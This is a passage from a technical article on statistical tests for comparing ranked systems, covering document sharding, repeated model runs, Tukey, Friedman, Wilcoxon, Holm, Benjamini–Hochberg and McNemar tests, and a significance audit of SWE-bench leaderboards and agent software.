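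Lin also checked how well the systems' ROUGE-1 scores agreed with human ratings. With a single document there was almost no correlation, and it took 96 documents for the average correlation to reach 0.80. For summaries of whole sets of documents, 15 sets were enough. With 136 documents, comparing each summary with three human summaries instead of one raised the correlation only from 0.83 to 0.84. Extra money for human summaries is therefore better spent on new documents than on more summaries of the same ones.

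Lin's intervals are for one system's average, so a paired comparison of two systems usually takes fewer documents.

### Splitting the document collection into shards

Adding search topics takes a lot of work because people have to judge which documents are relevant to each one. To get more scores from existing topics, Ferro and Sanderson (2019) randomly divided the document collection into parts called shards and scored each search engine separately on each shard. With five shards, 50 topics yield 250 scores per engine instead of 50.

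The extra scores make it possible to estimate interactions, which the ordinary two-way table cannot separate from noise. Ferro and Sanderson could then remove from the error the fact that an engine does unusually well on some topics, and also that some topics are harder on some shards. They compared 129 runs from TREC-8, which form 8,256 pairs, using Tukey's test:

| Analysis | Significant pairs | Runs in the top group |
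|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, system and topic effects | 3,423 | 7 |
| Five shards, system and topic effects | 4,607 | 2 |
| Five shards, plus interaction of systems and topics | 5,133 | 1 |
| Five shards, all interactions of two factors | 5,935 | 1 |

The increase does not mean that 50 topics are enough. The 250 scores come in clusters of five per topic, just as the 500 sentences came in clusters of 50 per document. The interaction between systems and topics is the main reason another 50 topics might produce a different order, and it has been removed from the error. In the extreme case, an evaluator could split a collection into 50 shards and show that one system is significantly better on a single topic, without learning anything about other topics.

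The sharded analysis suits a narrower claim, that one engine is better than another on these 50 topics and would remain so with other documents of the same kind. A news-monitoring service with a fixed list of queries needs this kind of result. For a claim about new topics, the interaction between systems and topics belongs in the error. A simple way to include it is to average each engine's shard scores within each topic and run the ordinary ANOVA on the 50 averages. The threshold would then be roughly what it was without shards. Ferro and Sanderson treat the topics as fixed and leave treating them as a random sample to future work. They also suggest checking whether the order found on one collection holds on another, which would be a more convincing test than the number of significant pairs.

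Using many small shards also changes what the scores measure. When a web collection was split into two shards, the order of the engines had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their order on the whole collection. With 50 shards, the correlation was only 0.87.

*System Effect Estimation by Sharding* (Faggioli and Ferro, 2021) checked whether the results depend on how the documents are divided. It split the TREC-8 collection into five shards at random, repeated this five times, and compared the results for every two splits. No two splits found significant differences in opposite directions for the same pair of engines. With Tukey's test and all the interactions, the splits agreed 98% on which pairs differed significantly and 95% on which did not. A more lenient procedure, which limits the share of false results among the significant ones, found about 7,300 significant pairs instead of 5,900, but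 agreement on the pairs that did not differ significantly was only 85%.

This is good evidence that the random split does not matter much, and that Tukey's test gives steadier results than the lenient procedure. It does not show whether this holds for new topics, because all five splits used the same 50 topics.

### Running each system several times

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so another way to get more out of a small test set is to run each system on it several times. The noise in a score then has two parts. One is the luck of the attempt, which averaging over *r* runs divides by *r*. The other is how well the system suits that particular item, which stays the same however often the system runs. The MSE of the averaged scores is therefore

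item part + luck part / r

Wang measured both parts for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error due to luck. Averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter, but more attempts could never bring it below a sixth of its original size. Repeated runs are very effective here because closely related models tend to do well on the same tasks. Systems built in different ways usually have a larger item part, so repeated runs help them less.

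Evaluators who repeat runs should average them for each item before the ANOVA, because the variation between runs is too small an error term for claims about new items. Wang similarly points out that two models' score curves during training can stay clearly apart at every step without showing which model would do better on new questions, because every point comes from the same questions.

Suppose half of the MSE of 5.04 in the four-system example is luck. Five runs per document would lower the HSD from 4.22 to 3.27 points, and an unlimited number of runs would lower it to 2.98. Adding five documents, with one run each, would lower it to 2.75.

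## Choosing another test when the assumptions or the aim differ

Adding items or repeating runs lowers Tukey's threshold but does not make the test suitable for every leaderboard. The underlying ANOVA assumes normal errors with the same variance for every system. It also treats a point on one item as equal to a point on any other, which is doubtful when each item is a whole benchmark with its own scale. Controlling the family-wise error rate is also stricter than some evaluators need. Someone screening 200 systems to find 20 to examine further may accept a few false differences to find more real ones.

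### Shuffling the scores

The randomised Tukey HSD test does not assume normal errors. Like the ordinary test, it compares each gap with the widest gap that chance would produce among equally good systems, but it generates the chance gaps from the score table itself:

1. For each document, shuffle the scores among the systems.
2. Average each system's shuffled scores and record the gap between the highest and lowest average.
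3. Repeat this many times. Otero and colleagues used 100,000 shuffles.
4. For each pair of systems, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose recorded gap is at least as wide as the pair's real one.

If the systems are equally good, chance decided which system got which of a document's scores, so every shuffled table was as likely as the real one. The test shuffles scores only within each document, so an easy document stays easy and the comparison stays paired. Otero, Parapar and Ferro (2023), in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?*, chose this test to compare search engines because they considered the Bonferroni correction too conservative for so many pairs.

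The randomised test is much stricter than the ordinary one when the systems really differ. In the four-system example, a gap must reach between nine and ten points to be significant, compared with 4.22 points for the ordinary HSD. S4 is still significantly worse than S1 and S2, but its seven-point gap to S3 is no longer significant, and neither is S1's six-point lead over S3. The threshold rises because the test shuffles S4's low scores along with the others, and when those scores land on the same system they produce a wide gap. Shuffling adds the systems' sum of squares to the noise in the ANOVA, so the noise estimate becomes (493.75 + 60.5) / 15 = 36.95 instead of 5.04.

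If all the systems are equally good, the systems' sum of squares reflects only noise, and the randomised and ordinary tests have nearly the same threshold on a large test set. On a real leaderboard, the randomised threshold is higher. For the TREC-3 runs, it would be about 0.106 in average precision, compared with 0.082 for the ordinary HSD.

### Ranking the systems on each item

The Friedman test, which the economist Milton Friedman published in 1937, replaces the scores with ranks. On each item the best system gets rank 1, the next best rank 2, and so on, with tied systems sharing the average of their ranks. The test checks whether the systems' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. In the example, S1 comes first on every document except D2, where it is second, so its average rank is 1.2. The averages for S2, S3 and S4 are 2.0, 2.8 and 4.0.

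With *k* systems and *N* items, the Friedman statistic is

12N / (k(k + 1)) × (the sum of the squared average ranks − k(k + 1)² / 4)

which is 12.84 in the example. Like a significant F, a high value shows only that the systems are not all equal. To compare pairs, evaluators use the Nemenyi test, which applies Tukey's idea to the average ranks. Two systems differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

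CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

Here *q* is the studentized range value for unlimited degrees of freedom, divided by √2. For four systems it is 2.569, and with five documents the critical difference is 2.10 ranks. Only S1 and S4, which are 2.8 ranks apart, differ significantly. S2 beat S4 by 5 to 16 points on every document, but their average ranks are only 2.0 apart.

The critical difference is often large. For ten systems on 20 datasets, *q* is 3.164 and the critical difference is 3.03. A system that came first on all 20 datasets would therefore not be significantly better than one with an average rank of 4.

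Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended these tests for comparing machine-learning methods, where each item is a dataset and there are usually fewer than 30. Averaging scores over datasets can be meaningless, because a two-point gain where every method scores 97% is not comparable to a two-point gain where they score 60%. One very good or very bad result can also dominate the average. Ranks avoid both problems. Demšar adds that ANOVA's assumptions probably fail for such data, and that there are too few datasets to check whether the errors are normal.

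The overall Friedman test usually has only modestly less power than ANOVA. Demšar reports that Friedman compared the two on 56 problems in 1940, and they disagreed on six at the 5% level. Friedman's test found a significant difference on four of these and ANOVA on the other two. The Nemenyi test loses more power. Demšar compared four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. The Friedman test found a significant effect, but the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any pair, because the best and worst versions were 1.18 ranks apart, less than the critical difference of 1.25.

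Ranks also discard the size of the differences. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) objects that the Nemenyi test treats marginal and substantial wins the same way. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) points out that the test's result for two systems depends on which others are in the table, and recommends tests that use only the two systems' own scores, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

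### Testing each pair and correcting the p-values

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between two systems by size, ignoring their signs. On the five documents, S1's score minus S2's is 2, −2, 3, 5 and 2 points. The three differences of 2 share ranks 1 to 3 and get rank 2 each, the 3 gets rank 4 and the 5 gets rank 5. The ranks add up to 13 for the documents where S1 scored higher and 2 for the one where S2 did. If each difference were equally likely to favour either system, one of the two sums would be 2 or less in eight of the 32 possible outcomes, so the p-value is 25%. A large difference counts for more than a small one, but a single very large difference cannot dominate the result.

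An evaluator who tests every pair in this way still has to correct for the number of pairs. Holm's method sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest (*k* is now the number of pairs) and compares the smallest with 5%/*k*, the next with 5%/(*k* − 1), and so on. The first p-value that exceeds its threshold is non-significant, and so are all the p-values after it. Holm's method keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, as Bonferroni's does, and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's.

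The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those declared significant. It compares the *j*-th smallest of the *k* p-values with 5% × *j*/*k*, finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and declares that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value significant.

Like the coin-tossing test, the Wilcoxon test cannot return a p-value below 6.25% with five documents, so the table below uses paired t-tests instead.

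| Pair | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1–S4 | 0.08% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| S1–S3 | 0.20% | 1.00% | 1.67% |
| S3–S4 | 0.52% | 1.25% | 2.50% |
| S2–S4 | 0.74% | 1.67% | 3.33% |
| S2–S3 | 3.74% | 2.50% | 4.17% |
| S1–S2 | 15.4% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

Holm's method finds the same four differences as Tukey's HSD. Benjamini–Hochberg adds S2's lead over S3.

The choice between controlling the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate depends on whether one false result would do harm. If an evaluator wants to announce that one particular system beats another, controlling the false discovery rate offers little protection for that claim, because the rate is an average over the whole list of significant differences. Demšar considers methods that control the false discovery rate less suitable for machine learning because the researcher has to decide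 what rate is acceptable. This is a weak objection, since the researcher also has to choose an acceptable family-wise error rate.

Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or dependent in a particular way, a condition that comparisons of all pairs do not generally meet. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, works under any dependence. For k pairs, it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is 2.45 for six pairs and 4.4 for 45.

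### The case for Wilcoxon with Benjamini–Hochberg

Otero and colleagues compared these procedures in 2025 and recommended Wilcoxon tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Their simulations started from the 129 runs of TREC-8. For each run and topic, they fitted a curve giving the probability that the document at each rank was relevant. They could then draw any number of artificial result lists from that curve, or alter it to simulate a better system. They simulated comparisons of 3, 5 and 10 systems on 10, 30 and 50 topics.

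In the first experiment, all the systems came from the same curves and were equally good. Each error rate was an average over 129,000 simulated comparisons. Only the randomised HSD stayed at the intended 5% for every number of topics. Most of the other corrected tests made fewer errors than intended, especially those based on the t-test. Wilcoxon with Benjamini–Hochberg came very close to 5% with 50 topics. Benjamini–Yekutieli made even fewer errors than Bonferroni, which surprised Otero and colleagues. Its extra divisor makes the threshold for the smallest p-value several times stricter than Bonferroni's.

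Otero and colleagues found that ANOVA with the ordinary Tukey test made far too many errors with 50 topics and few systems. This is hard to explain, because when all the systems are equally good, the ordinary and randomised tests should have almost the same threshold, and more topics should bring them closer together. The paper gives no reason for the discrepancy, which may come from the way their software ran the test. Unless others reproduce the result, it is not a strong enough reason to abandon the ordinary HSD.

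In the second experiment, all the systems differed and a test had to detect every difference, a standard called complete power. The Wilcoxon test did best, both with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and uncorrected. The randomised HSD had almost no complete power with five or ten systems.

However, complete power is a poor way to compare these methods. Benjamini–Hochberg declares all *k* pairs significant whenever the largest p-value is at most 5% × k/k = 5%, and so do uncorrected tests. Because the two always have identical complete power, the result does not show that the correction never reduces power. Bonferroni and both versions of Tukey's test do badly on this measure because they apply the same strict threshold to every pair.

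The randomised HSD also loses power because shuffling counts real differences between systems as noise. Otero and colleagues attribute its low power to the need to beat the widest shuffled gap, but the ordinary HSD also uses the widest gap.

The experiment on error rates has a similar flaw. Otero and colleagues measured false positives only when all the systems were equal, the one case in which Benjamini–Hochberg controls both the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* notes that the two rates are equal when no real differences exist. Otherwise the false discovery rate is lower, so holding it at 5% can leave the family-wise error rate much higher.

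Suppose instead that ten systems form five pairs, with equal systems within each pair and large differences between pairs. Of the 45 comparisons, 40 then involve real and obvious differences. Benjamini–Hochberg finds all 40, which makes its threshold for the next p-value 5% × 41/45, or 4.6%. If the comparisons within the five pairs are independent, the chance of at least one false difference among them is about 21%. With 42 systems in 21 such pairs, it is about 65%, nearly as high as for the Newman–Keuls test. The method controls the false discovery rate, which is below 1% in both cases, but it does not guarantee that every difference in the table is real.

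Otero and colleagues also tested the methods on real data from the 2009 Million Query Track, in which 35 runs had scores on 687 topics. They treated two runs as truly different if their mean average precision over all the topics differed by more than 0.05 percentage points, as it did for 590 of the 595 pairs. They then drew 2,000 samples of topics at each sample size and measured each method's average power, the share of these differences that it found. Average power is a fairer measure than complete power. Among the corrected tests, Wilcoxon with Benjamini–Hochberg again did best, and the randomised HSD did worst with more than 50 topics. According to a chart in their conference slides, even the best methods found no more than about 60% of the differences with up to 100 topics.

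However, this experiment counted 590 of 595 pairs as different, so false positives could hardly lower a method's score. A method that called every pair different would have scored 100%. The cutoff is also so small that, if the noise was similar to TREC-3's, the standard error of a difference over 687 topics would be more than ten times as large, so the order of the closest pairs is uncertain.

An experiment that mixes equal systems with different ones, or small differences with large ones, is still missing. *Multiple Testing for IR and Recommendation System Experiments* (2024) partly filled this gap by simulating differences of mixed sizes. According to Otero and colleagues' summary, it preferred the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which produced the fewest false positives and still had good average power.

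### Whether to use the Wilcoxon test at all

The other half of the advice concerns the test for each pair, and Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*. They compared five tests on single pairs of search engines, using more than 500 million p-values. For each pair of real runs, they fitted a statistical model of how the two engines' scores were distributed and how they varied together across topics, then used it to simulate scores on 25, 50 or 100 new topics. They gave both engines the same distribution of scores so that their true means were equal and every significant result was an error.

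The paired t-test and the permutation test (the coin-tossing test from the beginning, applied to many random swaps) kept to the intended 5% error rate. The bootstrap test, which resamples the topics, reached 5.9% with 50 topics. The Wilcoxon test made too many errors, and on most measures its error rate rose with more topics. Its extra power was small. Urbano and colleagues recommended the t-test for comparing means and said that researchers should stop using the Wilcoxon test.

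The Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences between two systems' scores are symmetric. When they aren't, the test can give a significant result even if the means are equal, and more data makes this more likely. Suppose one system beats another by one point on 18 documents and loses by nine points on two. Their averages are identical, but the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.8%. The test has correctly detected that the first system does better on most documents, but a leaderboard that ranks by average score would put the two systems level.

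In Otero and colleagues' first experiment, all the systems' results for a topic came from the same curve, so a difference in one direction was exactly as likely as the same difference in the other. The Wilcoxon test's assumption of symmetric differences therefore held by construction. In Urbano and colleagues' simulation, the differences between engines could be asymmetric, as they are between real engines, so their experiment is a better guide to how the Wilcoxon test behaves on real leaderboards.

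Urbano and colleagues also counted how often a significant result favoured the worse engine. When one engine was truly better by 0.01 in average precision, the t-test with 50 topics gave a significant result in 9.5% of the comparisons, and about 7% of those results favoured the worse engine. When power is very low, the 5% level therefore overstates how well a significant difference identifies the better system.

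### Whether a significant difference reappears on other topics

A different way to judge a test is to repeat the evaluation with new topics. Ferro and Sanderson did this in their experiment on the 2004 robust track, which had 249 topics. Each of their 1,000 draws gave two sets of topics with none in common, and they tested all the pairs of runs on both. They called a measure of the result "bias": the share of significant differences in one set that were not significant in the same direction in the other. These are the figures for ANOVA with Tukey's HSD, first for all 110 runs and then for the runs that a single participant, FUB, submitted:

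| Topics in each set | Bias, all runs | Bias, FUB's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 98% |
| 10 | 38% | 98% |
| 25 | 18% | 93% |
| 50 | 14% | 71% |
| 125 | 9% | 22% |

The bias is lower for the whole track because it contains very good and very bad runs, which almost any set of topics separates. One team's runs are usually variants of the same engine with similar scores. Ferro and Sanderson argue that comparing one team's runs is closer to the situation of a researcher writing a paper, who wants to know whether a modified engine beats the previous version.

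They conclude that false positives are likely to be extremely common in such experiments. The bias figures alone do not show this, because a significant result can fail to reappear even when the difference is real. If a real difference has a 29% chance of reaching significance with 50 topics, then 71% of the significant results for that pair will not be significant in another set of 50. FUB's figure at 50 topics is therefore what one would expect if the differences were real and the test were weak.

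One of Ferro and Sanderson's examples fits this explanation. Two runs by another participant, RMIT, scored 0.719 and 0.653 on a different track, and the difference was significant when tested on all 50 topics together. When they split the topics into two halves of 25, the better run led in both halves, but significantly in only one, in 76% of the splits. Its lead was almost never significant in both. Splitting all the topics into two halves also exaggerates the failures, because the topics that favour a run in one half are missing from the other. When they drew topics with replacement instead, the bias for RMIT's runs fell from 44% to 30%.

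The experiment is still useful for planning. It shows that an evaluator who compares close variants of one system with 50 items should not expect a significant result to reappear in a second evaluation of the same size. It also supports correcting for multiple comparisons. In about one split in a thousand, uncorrected t-tests on one pair of RMIT's runs gave significant results in opposite directions in the two halves.

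### Which test to use

The choice depends mainly on the kind of score, the number of items and how much harm a false difference would do.

| Data and purpose | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Scores on a common scale, all pairs, no false differences wanted | ANOVA with Tukey's HSD |
| The same, with about 100 items or more and very unequal noise between pairs | Paired t-tests with Holm |
| Few items, clearly non-normal scores and no system far behind the rest | Randomised Tukey HSD |
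| Each item is a whole benchmark with its own scale | Wilcoxon tests with Holm, or Friedman and Nemenyi if there are few benchmarks |
| A long list to screen, where a few false differences are acceptable | Paired t-tests with Benjamini–Hochberg or Benjamini–Yekutieli |
| Two systems only | Paired t-test |

Pass-or-fail scores need tests designed for them, such as McNemar's. An evaluator who only wants to know which systems might be the best can use a less strict test than one that compares every pair.

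The figure of 100 items for Holm comes from Ferro and Sanderson's counts, in which t-tests with Bonferroni's correction overtook Tukey's HSD between 75 and 125 topics, depending on the number of runs. Holm's method might overtake Tukey's a little sooner.

For comparing systems across whole benchmarks, the Wilcoxon test is preferable to Nemenyi's because its result for two systems does not depend on the others. However, it cannot produce a small enough p-value from only a few benchmarks. With Holm's correction, four systems need at least eight benchmarks before any pair can be significant, and ten systems need at least 11. A significant Wilcoxon result supports the claim that one system tends to beat another across benchmarks, but not that its average is higher.

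On very large test sets, the choice of test matters less than the size of the difference between systems. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand, in *Inference at Scale*, found no difference in power between tests on large samples of search and recommendation data, where most tests were certain to find significant differences. They advise against the Wilcoxon test for such large samples and recommend judging practical importance by the size of the difference.

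## Grouping systems on pass-or-fail benchmarks

Coding benchmarks usually record only whether a program passed its tests, and multiple-choice benchmarks only whether an answer was right. Suppose the evaluator in the four-system example did the same, and gave a 1 for 65 points or more and a 0 for anything less:

| Document | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
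| D3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Passes** | **3** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

S2 now leads because it scored 66 on D2, while S1 scored 64. S3 now ties with S1, although it trailed S1 on every document. All the systems get the same result on D1, D3 and D4, so the ranking depends on only two documents.

### Variance and disagreement

If a system solves a share *p* of the items, its 0-or-1 scores have variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. ANOVA's assumption of equal variance can therefore fail when the systems' scores are far apart.

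In a paired comparison, the variance depends on how often the two systems disagree. Let *b* be the number of items that only system A solves and *c* the number that only system B solves. A's lead is b − c items, and the items that both solve or both fail don't affect it. As in Kotawala's sample-size formula, the variance of the score differences is the share of items on which the two systems disagree, minus the square of the gap between their scores. When the scores are similar, the variance is almost exactly that share.

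That share varies a great deal from pair to pair. Among neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found correlations between 0.45 and 0.99. Tukey's HSD would apply one pooled threshold to all of them, which would be much too strict for two models that give nearly identical answers and too lenient for two that often disagree. *Peruvian License Plate Recognition at the Edge*, which compares programs that read the same plates, rejects one-way ANOVA for pass-or-fail data because the scores are not continuous, normal, equally variable or independent. Including item effects accounts for the dependence between scores on the same plate, and averages over hundreds of items are close to normal anyway, so the remaining objection is unequal variance.

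Pairing still reduces the number of questions a test needs. For 40 pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kotawala calculated that an unpaired test needs a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

### Cochran's Q

Cochran's Q plays the part of the F test for pass-or-fail scores. Let *G* be the number of items a system solves, *B* the number of systems that solve an item, and *T* the total number of passes in the table. With *m* systems,

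Q = (m − 1) × (m × ΣG² − T²) / (m × T − ΣB²)

where ΣG² adds up the squares over systems and ΣB² over items. If the systems are equally good, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. An item that every system solves, or that none does, leaves Q unchanged. In Binghamton University's *Cochran's Q Test*, eight people each have a yes-or-no outcome under five conditions. One person has the same outcome under all five and drops out, and the other seven give a Q of 6.95 and a p-value of 0.14.

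In the four-system example, Q = 3 × (4 × 38 − 12²) / (4 × 12 − 42) = 4, and the chi-squared approximation gives a p-value of 26%. But the approximation needs at least four systems and 24 scores, according to SimFIT, a statistics package, and only eight scores remain here once D1, D3 and D4 drop out. If the systems are equally good, the single pass on D2 could have gone to any of the four, and so could the single failure on D5. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, 12 give a Q of 4 and the other four give 0, so the exact p-value is 75%.

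A significant Q, like a significant F, shows only that the systems are not all equally good. An evaluator who corrects the pairwise tests with Holm's method does not need to compute Q first.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares two systems using only the items on which they disagree. If A and B are equally good, each disagreement is a coin toss, and the difference b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c). The lead is significant at the 5% level if

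|b − c| ≥ 1.96√(b + c)

With only two systems in the table, Cochran's Q equals (b − c)²/(b + c), so the two tests agree.

Suppose A solves 380 of 500 tasks and B solves 370. If A alone solves 12 tasks and B alone solves two, the lead must be at least 1.96 × √14 = 7.3 tasks to be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, so a lead of ten is significant. If A alone solves 40 and B alone solves 30, the threshold rises to 16.4 tasks, and the same lead is not significant. A leaderboard would show 76% and 74% in both cases. Since every pair has its own threshold, letters for McNemar results should be assigned with the insert-and-absorb method, not by grouping runs of neighbouring systems.

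The formula is an approximation, and an exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities instead. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a trial with 161 patients, of whom 16 gained a complete response after a treatment and six lost one. The formula gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test 0.053. The two p-values can also fall on opposite sides of 0.05 on large benchmarks. For Kotawala's two models on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, the p-value of 0.049 rises to 0.054 with the exact test.

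Fagerland and colleagues calculated the error rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test was very conservative, with an average false positive rate of only 2%. The approximate formula's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5%, and it had almost as much power as the formula.

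On a small benchmark, the exact test may be unable to detect any difference between systems. It needs at least six disagreements, all in favour of the same system, so the smallest gap it can detect is 6/n. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) applies this limit to AssistantBench, a set of 33 web tasks. The smallest detectable gap there is 18.2 percentage points, but the best and worst of the 32 agent runs were only 15.2 points apart. On 48 tasks from SWE-bench, the leading agent run solved seven more than a run that cost a fifth as much, but the difference was not significant. That result does not show that the cheaper agent is as good. The 90% interval for the difference lay within ten points of zero in only 4.8% of all pairs on those tasks.

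Correcting for multiple comparisons leaves fewer significant differences. On the same 48 tasks, Srinivasan and Menzies compared all 561 pairs of 34 agent runs. With the exact test, 36.9% of the pairs showed no significant difference without correction, 40.1% with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 62.6% with the Bonferroni correction.

### The SWE-bench audit

SWE-bench publishes the result of every entry on every task, so anyone can count the tasks that one entry solved and another did not. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 254 entries on four versions of the benchmark, using the leaderboards as they stood on 30 July 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solved the same 378 tasks, and each solved 18 that the other did not.

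The number of tasks that can affect a comparison depends on which entries the evaluator compares:

| Entries compared | Tasks all solve | Tasks none solves | Tasks that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |

Liu and colleagues then ran the exact McNemar test on neighbouring entries in the top thirty, or on all the entries where there were fewer than thirty.

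| Version | Tasks | Entries tested | Gap between first and last (points) | Neighbouring pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 | 0 of 11 |
| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 | 14 of 23 |

None of the 29 comparisons between neighbouring systems on Verified was close to significant. The smallest p-value was 0.545, so a less cautious test than the exact one, or a correction for multiple comparisons, would not have changed the result. Neighbours typically differed by one task in their totals but disagreed on 61 tasks, and with that many disagreements a lead must reach 16 tasks to be significant. On the Test version, neighbours were typically 42 tasks apart, and the larger number of tasks made gaps easier to detect.

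Testing only neighbours is a harsh way to judge a leaderboard, though. When the scores of thirty entries span 44 tasks, neighbours differ by one and a half tasks on average, and adding entries within that range makes the gaps smaller. Of all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly without correction and 41 after Holm's correction. If all thirty entries were equally good, about 22 pairs would differ significantly without correction on average, so most of the 194 differences are probably real.

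The leaders are hard to order because their totals are nearly equal and the tasks that only one of two entries solved are split almost evenly between them. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to overlap in the tasks the leaders solved. Among the 16 entries that solved at least 370 tasks, the stronger of two typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one did, compared with 77.4% if their successes were unrelated. But overlap by itself would make the entries easier to order. If the stronger entry solved everything the weaker one did, six extra tasks would be enough for significance.

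### Tiers, dropped tasks and new tasks

Liu and colleagues sorted the top thirty into tiers by comparing each entry with the leader of its tier, using uncorrected tests.

| Tier | Entries | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 382–396 |
| 2 | 12 | 362–378 |
| 3 | 10 | 352–359 |

The last entry in tier 1 and the first in tier 2 are four tasks apart, and the difference is not statistically significant. With Holm's correction for all 435 pairs, the same rule gives two tiers, of 19 and 11 entries. The choice of correction therefore moves eleven entries from the second tier to the first, although the task results are the same.

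Dropping the tasks that every leading entry solves or fails widens the gaps between their scores but doesn't make the differences any more significant. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that separate the top twenty, the gap between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Dropping a task on which two entries agree changes neither *b* nor *c*, and only divides the same lead by a smaller number of tasks. Three neighbouring pairs changed places, but these must involve entries below 20th place, because all of the top twenty had the same result on every dropped task.

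Adding more tasks of the same kind would separate the systems very slowly. Multiplying the number of tasks by *k* multiplies the lead by *k* but the threshold only by √k, so a pair becomes significant when k ≥ 1.96²(b + c)/(b − c)². For the neighbouring pairs at the top of Verified, excluding two exact ties, the median *k* needed was 52, or about 26,000 tasks.

Liu and colleagues recommend adding tasks on which the systems disagree and that tend to favour one of them. For a pair that disagrees on 54 of 500 tasks, they calculate that about 900 tasks would be enough to separate them if 60% of the disagreements went one way. The arithmetic is correct, but choosing tasks because they favour one system would decide the winner in advance. An evaluator can look for harder or more varied tasks, but has to choose them without knowing which systems solve them.

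### Models and their agent software

Each SWE-bench entry combines a language model with agent software, which controls what the model reads, which tools it has and when it stops. Liu and colleagues found that the same model's score could vary widely with the software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine kinds of agent software, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Among models paired with at least two kinds, the median range was 15.6 points, nearly twice the gap between first and thirtieth place.

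The best agent software also depended on the model. In six of nine comparisons, one program's lead over another changed significantly when the model changed, and in two of them the order reversed. Teams submitted these entries voluntarily, so better software may have come from teams that worked harder. Only 61 of the 134 entries on Verified named a single model in usable form. Repeated entries with the same model and software differed by a median of 27 tasks.

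Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, removed most of these problems with a controlled experiment. Two versions of the software ran the same model, Qwen3.6, on the same 169 tasks from Verified. The standard version showed the model its whole history until it ran out of room. The modified version shortened old results and stepped in when the model repeated itself. With little room for the history, the modified version solved 72 tasks and the standard one 43 (exact McNemar test, p < 0.0001). With plenty of room, the two did about equally well. The 169 tasks come from only a few code repositories, and the difference in solved tasks was not significant when Lewis treated each repository as one item and corrected for six tests. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about these tasks but weaker evidence about other repositories.

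Lewis also ran one model, GPT-5.5, with two agent programs on all 500 tasks of Verified, and the results differed on 62 tasks (12.4%). Liu and colleagues found about as many disagreements between neighbouring entries, though chance variation between attempts contributes to both figures. A significant difference between two entries shows that one combination of model and software beats another, so an evaluator who wants to compare models has to run them with the same software. Even then, the scores depend on the setup. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, upgraded its agent software, test environment and token limits for the benchmark in February 2026, the scores of the models it tested rose significantly.

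### Old entries and flawed tasks

The entries that Liu and colleagues audited date from 2023 to 2025, so the tiers do not describe models released in 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

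A task that rejects every correct solution drops out of a McNemar test because all systems fail it. A task that one model memorised in training counts as a win for that model, and no significance test can distinguish it from a win by skill. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found no significant relation between a task's age and the leading systems' success on it, but age is a weak indicator when all the tasks are public. They also argue that the 51 tasks no leading system solves are mostly hard, not broken, because human annotators had expected them to take longer than the others. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

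### Nine models on MMLU

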